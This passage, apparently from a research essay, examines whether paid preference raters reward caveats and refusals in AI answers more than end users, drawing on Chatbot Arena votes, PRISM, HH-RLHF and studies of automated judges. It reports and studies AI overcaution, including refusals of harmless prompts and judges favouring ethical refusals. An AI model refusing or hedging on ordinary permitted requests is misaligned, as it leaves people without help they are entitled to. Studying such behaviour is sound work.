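None of these features compares an answer with the same answer plus a warning. Movva and colleagues measured a dozen broad features across several datasets, including whether an answer gives cautious, context-dependent explanations. But that feature contrasts such explanations with refusals and categorical judgments, so an answer could score highly without a caveat, and adding a line about kidney disease to a plain answer might hardly change its score.

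The effect of caveats also tends to disappear when researchers prepare the data. Two answers that differ by one line are nearly tied, and Anthropic told workers to choose a button near the middle of the scale when two replies were equally helpful. Bai and colleagues then discarded every comparison with the weakest level of preference. For PRISM, Movva and colleagues compared only the best and worst answers at each turn. Both steps sensibly reduce noise but remove many of the pairs in which a small caveat would have decided the outcome.

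Controlling for length creates a subtler problem, because a caveat always adds words. The regression compares an answer that has a caveat with one of the same length that uses those words for something else, such as an extra fact about dosage. That is the right comparison for finding out whether raters like the warning or merely the length, but in the painkiller example the other answer just leaves the caveat out. A rater who showed no preference for warnings in the regression could still pick the longer answer almost every time.

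The associations are not necessarily causal either, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although about three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. This was probably because the subject was irrelevant. People who asked for outfit ideas or help with a first website got a lecture on their environmental impact. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability where it matters. An assistant might similarly learn from pointless medical warnings to leave out the useful ones.

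We also can't attribute the differences between datasets to pay or to whose question was being answered, because the prompts, raters, instructions and sources of the answers differed too. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, while a single model wrote all the candidate answers for Community Alignment after the researchers asked it to express diverse values. HH-RLHF used Anthropic's early models, and people wrote the Reddit comments. If PKU-SafeRLHF raters seem more cautious than Reddit voters, it may be because they answered to an employer or because they saw far more requests for help with crimes.

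Anthropic came close to making a much better comparison. Bai and colleagues had some workers review each other's conversations and rate the same pairs of replies as the original author. Only one of the two raters had asked the question, but both were the same kind of worker and had the same employer. The researchers wanted to measure data quality, and dropped the method because authors who discussed difficult topics often got lower agreement scores. They did not report whether reviewers picked the more cautious reply more often than authors did.

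## How users vote on caveats and refusals in answers to their own questions

The proposed explanation holds only if end users reject caveats that raters reward. Votes and chat logs show that end users dislike refusals. The evidence that they dislike caveats is much weaker, and it depends on how researchers define a caveat and which answers they compare with the caveated ones.

### How Chatbot Arena collects votes

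Most of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the site is free, requires no registration and doesn't pay its users. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two models that the site picks at random, and can vote for either answer, declare a tie or reject both. The site names the models only after the vote, so a visitor can't simply back a favourite company.

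Pasch analysed 49,938 comparisons in which the visitor sent one prompt and judged two answers to it. Pasch left out longer conversations because in those a visitor may reword the request or try to talk the model out of refusing. The comparisons come from a set that the Arena's operators released in 2024 for a prediction contest. The votes date from 2023 and early 2024, and the models include GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Their developers have since replaced all three several times.

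Pasch sorted the answers into five kinds. Ordinary answers do what the visitor asked. The other four kinds mention either an ethical limit (a concern about safety, law or morals) or a technical one (something the model doesn't know or can't do), and either refuse the task or attempt it anyway. An answer that attempts the task despite an ethical concern contains a caveat. In one example, a visitor asked for a betting formula to recover losses, and the answer expressed disapproval of gambling before listing some formulas.

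The technical category mixes caveats with hedges. In its example, a user asked for Real Madrid's next line-up, and the model gave a likely team after hedging that it couldn't be sure.

| Kind of answer | Number | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical caveat | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical caveat | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
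| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |

The penalty for refusing is enormous. An ethical refusal beat an ordinary answer in only one comparison out of 25.

### Which caveats the votes cover

Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a language model to label the rest. On answers held back from training, this classifier matched the hand labels 88% of the time. This is weaker evidence of its accuracy on ethical caveats, which made up 2.9% of the hand-labelled answers, or about 100. About 20 of those would have been among the held-back answers, so the classifier could have got them all wrong and still scored 88% overall.

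The classifier also learned from an unusual selection of comparisons. To find enough examples, Pasch searched for ones containing phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "as an AI model". The painkiller answer's advice that some readers ask a pharmacist contains no such phrase. The classifier reads at most 512 tokens, roughly 380 words, of the prompt and answer combined, so it misses a referral at the end of a long answer.

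Many answers with a caveat like the one about painkillers are therefore probably in the "ordinary" row. The 1,235 ethical caveats are probably mostly statements of disapproval or "As an AI" disclaimers. Such disclaimers have largely disappeared from answers to written medical questions, so these votes mostly concern something assistants have largely stopped doing.

### Opponents and length

Ethical caveats won only 27% of their comparisons with ordinary answers. They won 38% of their comparisons overall, slightly more than ordinary answers did, but that figure overstates how much users like them. A prompt that leads one model to add an ethical caveat often leads the other to refuse, and refusals lose to almost any other kind of answer.

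If 31% of comparisons between two ordinary answers are ties, each answer wins about 34.5% of the time on average, because neither has an advantage. Compared with that baseline, the 27% figure means that an ethical caveat lowers an answer's win rate by 7 or 8 percentage points.

Regressions that adjust for the opponent's behaviour, the length of both answers and their similarity to the prompt give nearly the same result. The table shows how many points lower each kind of answer's win rate is than an ordinary answer's. The right-hand column comes from a companion paper on the same votes, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), which also had automated judges evaluate the pairs.

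| Kind of answer | Also adjusting for which model wrote it | Without that adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical caveat | −7.3 | −6.3 |
| Technical caveat | −9.8 | −9.0 |
| Ethical refusal | −37.5 | −32.2 |
| Technical refusal | −21.4 | −20.0 |

The penalty for caveats doesn't shrink when the regression controls for the model, so caveats don't lose only because weak models use them more. The estimate for ethical caveats is imprecise, though, and the companion figure of 6.3 points is compatible with a true value between about 3 and 10.

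Arena visitors prefer longer answers. In the companion regression, one standard deviation of extra length adds 10.8 points to the win rate. As with the rater data, adjusting for length compares a caveat with other text of the same length, but the real alternative is a shorter answer without the caveat.

If a caveat adds a tenth of a standard deviation to an answer's length, the regression predicts a loss of 6.3 points for the caveat and a gain of about 1.1 for the extra words, for a net loss of about 5.2 points. A caveat would have to add nearly 0.6 of a standard deviation to offset its penalty, which is probably far more than one line. Even this estimate understates the penalty, because longer answers presumably win by tending to contain more useful material, and a sentence of warning may add none. A better regression would control for the length of the answer without the caveat.

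A penalty this large would be enough to change an assistant's behavior. In the regression that adjusts for the model, an ethical caveat also raises the chance of losing by 11.3 percentage points. An answer that would otherwise win 34.5% of votes and lose 34.5% would, with the caveat, win about 27% and lose about 46%, which is 37% of the votes that have a winner. Under the invented settings used earlier, where the original model adds a caveat 20% of the time, training on such votes would cut that rate to about 0.1%. If companies trained on votes like these, that could be one reason the old disclaimers faded.

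The link between caveats and votes is still only a correlation, because the Arena assigns models at random but not caveats. Pasch's category also includes partial and hypothetical answers, so a visitor who voted against an answer in it may have disliked its vagueness and hardly noticed the warning.

### Refusals that users mind less

Most of the ethical refusals look unnecessary. Pasch ran the prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as hate speech or requests for help with crimes. It flagged only 30% of the prompts that models had refused on ethical grounds. Many of the unflagged prompts were harmless or ambiguous, such as jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% of their comparisons, and refusals of flagged ones won 11%.

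Users tolerated refusals most when the prompt was about something illegal, but refusals still won 15% of comparisons and lost 34%. The raters in PKU-SafeRLHF, by contrast, clearly favoured refusing harmful requests. This contrast fits a gap between users and raters, but the psychology of choosing for others isn't needed to explain it, since the raters may have been thinking of the people the requests could harm.

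Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 points higher, perhaps because they gave a reason or suggested an alternative. Refusals that stayed closer to the topic of the prompt also did slightly better.

Users dislike refusals enough to affect competition between companies. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena votes to model which assistants people would choose. They found that proprietary models gave better answers but refused more, which let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts.

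### Newer votes

The best recent analysis of Arena votes, Fradkin, Si and Zervas's *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), measures hedging but not caveats or refusals. It uses 128,317 English-language comparisons, covering 105 models, from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. One language model marked which answers contained hedging, and another scored every answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10. The researchers could then compare answers that were equally accurate, equally long and similarly formatted.

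Tentative hedging lowered an answer's score by 0.10 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so an answer with a tentative hedge should win about 47.5% of the time against an otherwise identical answer without one. The penalty for what the researchers call assertive hedging was half as large.

Voters disagree a lot around these averages. The estimated spread of tastes implies that about 37% of voters prefer the answer with tentative hedging. However, the model treats each vote as coming from a different person, so some of this spread may reflect the same people wanting different things on different occasions.

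The penalty is much smaller than the 9 or 10 points that Pasch found for technical caveats, many of which are hedges. Newer models may hedge more sensibly. Fradkin and colleagues also held accuracy constant, which may matter because a model that admits it can't do something often goes on to do it badly. Voters in 2024 and 2025 only mildly disliked uncertain wording, and there is no equally recent figure for warnings.

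### Whether people keep talking after a refusal

Voting takes no effort and ends the exchange, so it helps to know what people do when an assistant refuses them in ordinary use. Kireyev measured whether they sent another message. With Koala-13b, an early open model, people were an estimated 3 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after other replies, and the true difference could be zero. This estimate accounts for the fact that people who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever reply they get. Without that adjustment, the difference was 21 points.

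The adjustment relies on the fact that language models choose their words partly at random. The same model can refuse a request in one conversation and fulfil it in another. One prompt, for a story based on the Disney film *Encanto*, appeared word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4, which refused it nine times and wrote the story once. Kireyev's method has three steps:

1. It turns each opening prompt into an embedding and adds a risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool.
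2. It estimates from these how likely the model was to refuse the prompt, and how likely the user was to continue with and without a refusal.
3. It combines the estimates with what users actually did, giving more weight to the answered prompts that most resemble refused ones.

If the model refuses one of two similar prompts purely by chance, any remaining difference in what users do next must come from the refusal.

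Kireyev applied this to 19 samples, each covering one model in one collection of logs, and 13 gave precise enough estimates. In seven of the 13, a refusal made people less likely to continue, by between 2.9 and 17.4 points. The other six showed no clear effect. The drop was largest for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and smaller for the November 2023 version (13.4 points) and the January 2024 version (9.8 points).

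The penalty for refusing also depended on who was asking. For GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic but 2.9 in a sample selected for risky prompts. Some people who make risky requests evidently expect a refusal and try again. In the sample for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the follow-up messages were empty, which made the model produce a new answer. Of the rest, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request.

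This makes continued conversation an ambiguous measure of satisfaction, because a frustrated user may keep trying and a satisfied one may leave with the answer. Both behaviours would make refusals seem to bother users less than they do, so the six unclear results don't show that users are happy to be refused. The same method could test caveats, since a model may add a referral on one occasion and omit it on the next.

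### Paid people in the user's place

Unlike typical raters, Arena visitors are unpaid and vote on answers to their own questions. Studies of paid people who take the user's place can help separate the effect of pay from the effect of perspective.

PRISM, whose paid participants wrote their own prompts, provides the most direct measurement of how users rate caveats. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 of its ratings from 1,396 people. It counted phrases of caution in each answer and compared answers to the same prompt, holding length and ten other features constant. An increase of one standard deviation in these phrases changed the rating by 0.05 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of 0.16. Phrases typical of refusals and AI disclaimers lowered the rating by 2.14 points, and extra length raised it by 5.56.

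So on average, these participants neither rewarded nor punished words of caution, and they may not have noticed them. Chen and colleagues also tested whether caution phrases predicted how safe people thought their favourite answer was, and found almost no relationship. But counting phrases is a crude measure, because it averages people's reactions to useful and needless warnings.

Unpaid visitors to the Arena penalised caveats, while PRISM's paid participants ignored them. Pay could explain this difference, but so could the topics, since PRISM's participants often discussed values and controversial subjects, or the studies' different definitions of caution. The two studies' results on refusals agree, which suggests that being paid doesn't by itself make people like refusals.

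Two experiments had similar results. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 paid participants in the United States to imagine being the user. Each participant chose topics from a list and read a ready-made request with a harmless or harmful reason for making it. For example, someone might want classic jokes for a book on humor or for material to offend people. The participant then saw one of five kinds of reply and rated it.

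People preferred a full answer to every kind of refusal, and a flat "I can't answer that" did worst. Explaining the refusal or suggesting a related topic helped somewhat. The most popular alternative to a full answer was a vague, general reply with no mention that anything was being withheld. It lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The reason for the request made little difference overall, so participants playing someone with bad intentions also wanted the full answer.

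That result suggests that people dislike being refused more than they dislike getting less information. A caveat doesn't refuse the request, which is another reason not to assume that people who dislike refusals also dislike caveats. However, the participants were role-playing, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't check that they stayed in role.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied refusals based on lack of knowledge rather than ethics. They showed 599 paid participants 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance, with correct or wrong answers. Most participants also saw some refusals. People rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. They were most satisfied with correct answers, then with wrong ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

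Explanations clearly raised satisfaction with refusals only when refusals were rare. When an assistant refused two of the 18 questions, adding a reason such as conflicting information raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four, the rise was from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. People judged the assistant's other answers no more accurate than those of an assistant that never refused. If caveats work like refusals, users may tolerate occasional warnings but tire of constant ones, though Nahar and colleagues didn't test that.

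These participants hadn't asked the questions and lost nothing if an answer was wrong. Their preference for a wrong answer over a refusal might weaken if they had to act on the answer. Neither experiment had a group judge answers on someone else's behalf or compared a full answer with the same answer plus a caveat. The experiments show that paid participants can dislike refusals as much as users seem to, but not whether judging for someone else would change that.

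### Votes without consequences

Arena visitors are not typical users either. They choose to visit a site for comparing models, and many are probably there to test them. Fradkin and colleagues classified only 16% of the prompts as requests for practical guidance. Their results also suggest that few voters were about to rely on an answer. A perfectly accurate answer beat one that scored 7 out of 10 for accuracy only 57% of the time, whereas an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time. (Errors by the model that scored accuracy may account for part of this.)

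The lack of consequences is a serious problem when users vote on caveats. A visitor who asks about ibuprofen and paracetamol only to compare models has no use for a warning, and neither does a paid rater who makes up the question. Even a visitor with a headache votes within moments, after spending time on the warning but before any harm could occur.

Arena votes may therefore make caveats look less popular than they are among people who intend to act on the advice. The evidence that users dislike caveats comes mainly from 1,235 Arena answers, and the PRISM ratings don't confirm it. Users' dislike of refusals also appears outside the Arena, in chat logs and among paid participants.

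The votes could also understate how much users dislike referrals, because a single vote between two anonymous models doesn't measure how irritating a referral becomes when someone reads it every day.

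## Other explanations, including judges with nothing at stake

An automated judge is a language model that picks the better of two answers in place of a person. It won't take the painkillers, get tired of reading the same warning every week or lose its job over a bad choice. If automated judges reward caution more than users do, a gap can arise even when no person is choosing for a stranger or worrying about a reviewer.

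### Refusals and caveats before an automated judge

Pasch had GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B judge the Arena comparisons that users had voted on. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama, compared with 8% with users.

Part of the difference arises because the judges rarely declare ties, so every kind of answer wins more often. For ordinary answers, users declared a tie 31% of the time, GPT-4o 9% and Llama 3%. The table therefore shows how often each kind of answer won when there was a winner.

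| Kind of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Ethical caveat | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| Technical caveat | 43% | 47% | 45% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |

The judges were much more lenient than users toward refusals that cited ethics, but they treated refusals that cited a technical limit about as users did. A general tolerance for unhelpful answers therefore doesn't explain their leniency. Users penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones, and both judges did the reverse.

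The AI judges penalised ethical caveats about as much as users did. After adjusting for length and for the opponent's behaviour, an ethical caveat lowered an answer's win rate by 4.9 points with GPT-4o, 10.6 with Llama and 6.3 with users. Llama's figure is larger partly because its ties were rare, so an answer had more wins to lose. Pasch sorted the answers with the same classifier as before, so few of these caveats are likely to be referrals like the one in the painkiller answer.

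### Where the judges' caution comes from

The refusal result shows that an evaluator can be more cautious than users without having any of the motives the proposed explanation relies on. A gap between raters and users therefore does not prove a self-other difference.

But the judges learned from people, so if raters picked refusals because they were choosing for strangers, a model trained on those picks would also favour refusals, even without the raters' motive. Companies also train models on written policies about what to refuse. Pasch suspects that the judges favour ethical refusals because developers trained them to treat such refusals as good behaviour, but could not observe the training.

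Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how closely models copy raters' priorities. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and worked out which tended to win when two favoured different answers. Two reward models trained on HH-RLHF choices ranked 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the human raters. GPT-4o differed on 35% and DeepSeek-V3 on 53%. Evidently, a model trained directly on raters' choices can copy their priorities fairly well, and more closely than a general-purpose judge does. The comparison doesn't show where GPT-4o's caution came from, because OpenAI trained it on the choices of different raters.

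Newer judges show smaller gaps. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied Movva and colleagues' method to 27,734 comparisons from Community Alignment, PRISM and the Arena, with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges. The effect on an answer's win rate of fulfilling a harmful request instead of refusing it was about six points lower with GPT-5.1 and Claude than with people. When the request was merely sensitive, the effect was about four points lower with Claude than with people, while the other two judges were close to people. Only Claude leaned towards answers that mentioned an AI's limitations or added disclaimers.

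These gaps aren't directly comparable with Pasch's. The people in this study include the paid participants of PRISM and Community Alignment, so the study doesn't isolate users. The researchers also removed questions with a factually correct answer, which probably excludes most questions like the one about painkillers. Still, judges from different companies differed in caution, which suggests that it depends on how each company trains its models. No one appears to have repeated either study with models released in 2026.

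Wedgwood and colleagues also report that GPT-5.1 strongly disfavored legal advice on Reddit that pointed to outside resources, while Reddit users favored it. However, GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit's votes only about 30% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. GPT-5.1 and Reddit users may have opposite preferences, but reversed labels in the data would produce the same figure.

### Following written rules

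Human raters may reward caution because their employer tells them to. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, gives a simplified example of such an instruction. When the assistant should refuse a request, the rater gives 7 out of 7 to a short apology with a statement that it can't help. The rater deducts a point for each flaw, such as a judgmental tone, and gives a 1 to any answer that contains the forbidden material. A rater who applies this rule will record a strong preference for refusals, whatever they think of the person asking.

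Scoring rules can also reward caveats mechanically, simply because a template mentions them. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how assistants respond to people in crisis, scores answers against lists of criteria. A drafting menu automatically added criteria about disclaimers to every list before clinicians edited the lists. The median model met only 8.3% of these disclaimer criteria.

Mu and colleagues also provide the best evidence against this explanation. They warn that raters may fall back on personal biases when instructions leave gaps, which can make the assistant overly cautious. In their experiments, an assistant trained on human safety ratings scored 91.7 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, and one trained only to be helpful scored 95.8. A third, trained with detailed rules that a model applied, scored 97.1. The third was about as safe as the first but refused substantially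 fewer harmless requests. If vague instructions lead to more caution, some of that caution probably comes from the raters. However, the experiments don't show whether raters would be any less cautious when judging answers to their own questions.

Raters also sometimes choose one answer when every relevant principle seems to favour the other. Buyl and colleagues looked at comparisons in which at least one of their 21 principles favoured an answer and none favoured the other. Raters chose the answer that no principle favoured 28.9% of the time in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. However, the raters had not been given those principles. GPT-4o also decided which answer each principle favoured, so some of these apparent departures may be its mistakes.

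An employer could test the self-other account against the instruction account by keeping the guidelines fixed and changing only whose question a rater is judging. If the self-other account is right, raters should reward more caveats in answers to a stranger's question than in answers to their own. If they are only following instructions, this change should make no difference, but a new guideline should alter their choices at once. Unlike accountability, the instruction account also predicts that conscientious raters will follow the guideline when nobody checks their work.

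### A warning as a sign of care

A rater who can't tell whether a medical answer is correct may look for signs of care, and a warning is easy to spot. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all answers are reliable, and that 60% of the reliable ones contain a warning but only 30% of the unreliable ones do. An answer is then 67% likely to be reliable if it contains a warning and 36% likely if it doesn't. A rater who cares only about accuracy should therefore prefer the answer with the warning.

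Evidence that raters do this is indirect. According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating chatbot answers treated dense text and many references as signs of quality, even if the references were irrelevant or not credible. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Some of them took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it made them more confident in the information.

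Todkar's ratings don't add much to those remarks. On a five-point scale, people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.23 to 3.40 on average, depending on where it appeared, and at 3.12 when the text had no disclaimer.

Some evidence also points the other way. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment noticed fewer mistakes in assertive answers, and raters usually mark hedges down. A warning could make an answer seem less confident and so less accurate. The explanation requires raters to take a warning as a sign of care but a hedge as a sign of ignorance, which is possible but needs a direct test.

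Even if raters do read warnings this way, that explains only why they favor warnings, not why end users supposedly like them less. Most end users can't check a medical answer either, so a warning should reassure them too. They would have a reason to reject it only if they knew something that raters don't, such as that their own kidneys are healthy.

Unlike the self-other account, this explanation predicts that raters will care less about warnings when they can check the facts. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human comparisons, let raters use a search engine. If warnings substitute for checking, these raters should reward them less than raters who can't search. The preference for warnings should also disappear when two answers differ only in the warning, because the rest of the text is equally reliable, whereas a rater who wants to protect a stranger would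 still choose the answer with the warning.

### Different people with different questions

Raters and users could also disagree on average without disagreeing about any particular question. Suppose that both groups pick the answer with a caveat in 70% of comparisons about medicine and 40% of comparisons about anything else. If 60% of the raters' questions are medical but only 10% of the users' are, then caveats win

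raters: 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%

users: 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 40% = 43%.

Raters seem to like caveats and users seem to dislike them, even though each person would make the same choices in either role. Training could greatly widen this difference. Under the invented training settings used earlier, a 58% win rate would put the caveat in about 86% of answers, while a 43% win rate would put it in about 1.5%.

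The people can differ as well as the questions. Mu and colleagues report that some raters, when ranking replies to requests about self-harm, favoured ones that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which was no help to users in other countries. These raters may have cared a lot about the user, but they seem to have pictured someone in the United States. Better information about the users would have corrected the mistake without making the raters less protective.

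Users also differ from one another. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo sample, where many people retried refused requests, Kireyev estimated that a refusal made people 8.2 points *more* likely to send another message, though the interval runs from −5.9 to 22.2. A company that compared its raters with users like these would measure a different gap than if it compared them with casual visitors.

The logic of this explanation is strong, and it applies to almost every comparison between the datasets discussed so far. It predicts that the gap will close if an employer recruits users as raters and gives them a representative sample of users' questions, but the self-other account predicts that some of the gap will remain, because these raters would still be judging answers for other people.

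### Preferences that aren't settled

Perhaps many raters have no stable preference to explain. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM in which the same person had scored identical or nearly identical exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of the pairs. One participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to an exchange in which the assistant answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help.

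They also analysed PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various *requests* were, again from 0 to 100. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100, but rated a differently worded request for the same thing 0. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

Removing inconsistent raters makes the data more cautious, which matters for the self-other account. On average, the more inconsistent half of the raters judged requests to be 13.19 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. According to the paper's abstract, removing inconsistent raters shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but in the results 13.19 is the gap between the two groups. If the groups contributed equally, removing the inconsistent half would shift the overall mean by about half that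 gap.

Some of the link between consistency and caution may come from the scale, because a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict themselves. But if the link is real, an employer who drops inconsistent raters to clean up the data will get more requests classed as harmful, and probably more reward for refusing them. Selecting raters this way could then create caution that looks like concern for strangers. PluriHarms contains no ratings of answers, though, so it can't show whether consistent raters also prefer answers with caveats.

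In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold a preference once they have stated it. Fifty people picked the better of two answers, then explained their choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and some praised the answer they had just rejected. This may partly reflect poor memory for unfamiliar text, since others gave reasons that fitted their original choice. The experiment doesn't show whether raters with weakly held preferences lean towards caution.

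People who choose for themselves are inconsistent too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants picked the answer they would prefer to receive, and ten of them repeated some of the comparisons three days later. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 17 of the 29 where they had originally called one answer only slightly better. A one-line caveat usually makes a small difference, so choices about caveats may be about as inconsistent.

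Random instability can't produce the proposed gap, because it only pulls a preference towards 50%. If 63% of raters with settled preferences would choose a caveat, and a third of all ratings are random, the overall share falls to about 59%. But instability could make raters easier to influence. Someone with no firm view about a warning may follow any hint in the guidelines or judge the answers only by their length.

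Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters who spend long periods under stress, for example because they also review disturbing material, might all change what they reward in the same direction, so the changes wouldn't average out. The paper proposes a test but has no data. If stress makes raters more cautious, they should reward warnings more after a difficult shift than before it, even when judging answers to their own questions.

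To distinguish unsettled preferences from a self-other difference, researchers would need to give the same people the same comparisons more than once in each role, judging for themselves and judging for someone else. If raters have no real view about caveats, their choices should vary about as much within a role as between roles. A self-other difference should consistently shift their choices towards caveats when they judge for someone else.

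### Feedback from models and written principles

Companies don't generally publish what share of their training feedback comes from models, so outsiders can't give a reliable figure. Ghafouri and colleagues write that automated judges increasingly replace human evaluators, but they still consider training on preferences central to safety, personalisation and evaluation.

Models first replaced human raters in judging harmlessness, the judgment most relevant to refusals. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes how, in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model compared two answers using a written list of principles, and its choices replaced people's harmlessness ratings. Later work found that model feedback could perform about as well as human feedback on summaries and on helpful and harmless dialogue.

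OpenAI's rule-based method shows how a company can combine the two sources. A model checks an answer for specific features, such as whether it refuses or criticises the user. The training reward is then

total reward = score from human helpfulness ratings + weighted sum of the rule features.

Mu and colleagues labelled only 518 answers by hand to tune the model that checks these features. Human raters still supplied the comparisons behind the helpfulness score, but none of those comparisons involved a request for unsafe content. The rules, rather than the raters' feelings about strangers, therefore largely determined when the assistant should refuse. But if a company uses a method like this and has no rule about warnings in answers to ordinary medical questions, human raters could still influence whether the answer about painkillers includes one.

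Developers can also set an automated judge's level of caution directly. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) instructed the judge to favour helpful completion over refusal in borderline cases. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scored answers to harmless prompts by averaging a reward model's score, which encouraged helpful answers, and a GPT-5-mini score, which discouraged refusals. Here the developers' instructions explain the judge's treatment of refusals better than any theory of how people choose for others.

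Rater psychology can still affect these systems indirectly, because a judge may have learned from older human choices. The same psychology may affect the people who write the judge's principles more than it affected the raters those principles replace. People who write a policy on medical advice decide what millions of strangers will read, and their employer may blame them if someone comes to harm. Experiments on choosing for others and on accountability could therefore apply to them, and one cautious sentence in their policy would affect every comparison the judge makes.

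## How well the cases fit together and how to test the explanation

Students choosing for a friend, doctors treating a patient and paid raters all make choices that affect someone else, but their situations differ in several ways. The last column of the table compares each group with people who choose or vote for themselves.

| Case | Who bears the outcome | Act | Who reviews it | Stakes | Direction |
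|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone and colleagues, physical safety | A close friend | Choosing | Nobody | Injury or illness, hypothetical | More cautious |
| Stone and colleagues, romance | A close friend | Choosing | Nobody | Rejection, hypothetical | Bolder |
| Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, cure-or-kill treatments | A stranger | Choosing | Nobody | Death or disability, hypothetical | More cautious |
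| Garcia-Retamero and Galesic, Spanish doctors | A patient | Choosing | Courts, in real practice | Illness, hypothetical | More cautious |
| Mendel and colleagues, psychiatrists | A patient | Advising | Nobody in the experiment | Relapse or side effects, hypothetical | More cautious, if relapse is the main risk |
| Pollmann and colleagues, no review | An anonymous partner | Choosing | Nobody | About €1 a round | Bolder at first |
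| Pollmann and colleagues, review before the result | An anonymous partner | Choosing | The partner | About €1 a round | More cautious by the last round |
| Paid raters judging other people's prompts | An unknown reader | Rating | The employer | Future work for the rater, sometimes health for the reader | Unknown for caveats |
| GPT-4o judging Arena answers | The visitor, if anyone | Rating | Nobody | None for the judge | Milder on refusals, similar on caveats |

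Paid raters judge text for readers they don't know, sometimes on health topics, while an employer checks their work. None of the experiments combines these features. The evidence that people are more cautious for others comes from health and safety decisions, mostly made for friends or patients. The best evidence on how people choose when their decisions are reviewed comes from investments of about €1. These results can explain why raters reward caveats only if both effects carry over to rating.

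### Is rating an answer like choosing for someone?

Unlike the people choosing in Batteux and colleagues' review, a rater doesn't make the decision for anyone, so the rater might be less concerned for the reader. But Mendel's psychiatrists only recommended treatments, and their self-other difference was among the largest in any of these studies. People can evidently still be cautious on someone else's behalf when that person makes the final decision.

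Some raters may be choosing on the developers' behalf rather than the reader's. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes projects in which raters act as an extension of the developers' judgment. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. In an earlier project (2019), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues explained the task partly through about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves. A rater in such a project has to work out which answer a researcher would pick. Any self-other difference in the data might then come from the researchers, through their instructions.

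It is also unclear whether the answer with the caveat is less risky. *Code Red!* (2025), a paper about harmful programming requests, classes a harmful answer as harmful even if it carries a warning. It argues that a warning leaves the danger in place and shifts responsibility to the user, who may ignore or misunderstand it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) suggests that disclaimers may work best on new or occasional users, because people who see unfounded warnings often learn to ignore them. In Todkar's small study, a prominent banner above texts about AI had no more reported influence than having no disclaimer (3.11 and 3.12 out of 5).

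In the earlier arithmetic, the caveat about painkillers had an expected benefit of 0.5. Suppose that figure assumes half of the readers at risk follow the caveat, and that repetition cuts the proportion to one in ten. The benefit then falls to 0.1. Suppose also that the caveat scares 2% of readers into needlessly enduring the headache, at a loss of 10 each. The average loss is 0.2 per reader, twice the benefit, even before counting the time it takes to read the caveat. A rater with extra concern for the reader should therefore prefer to leave it out.

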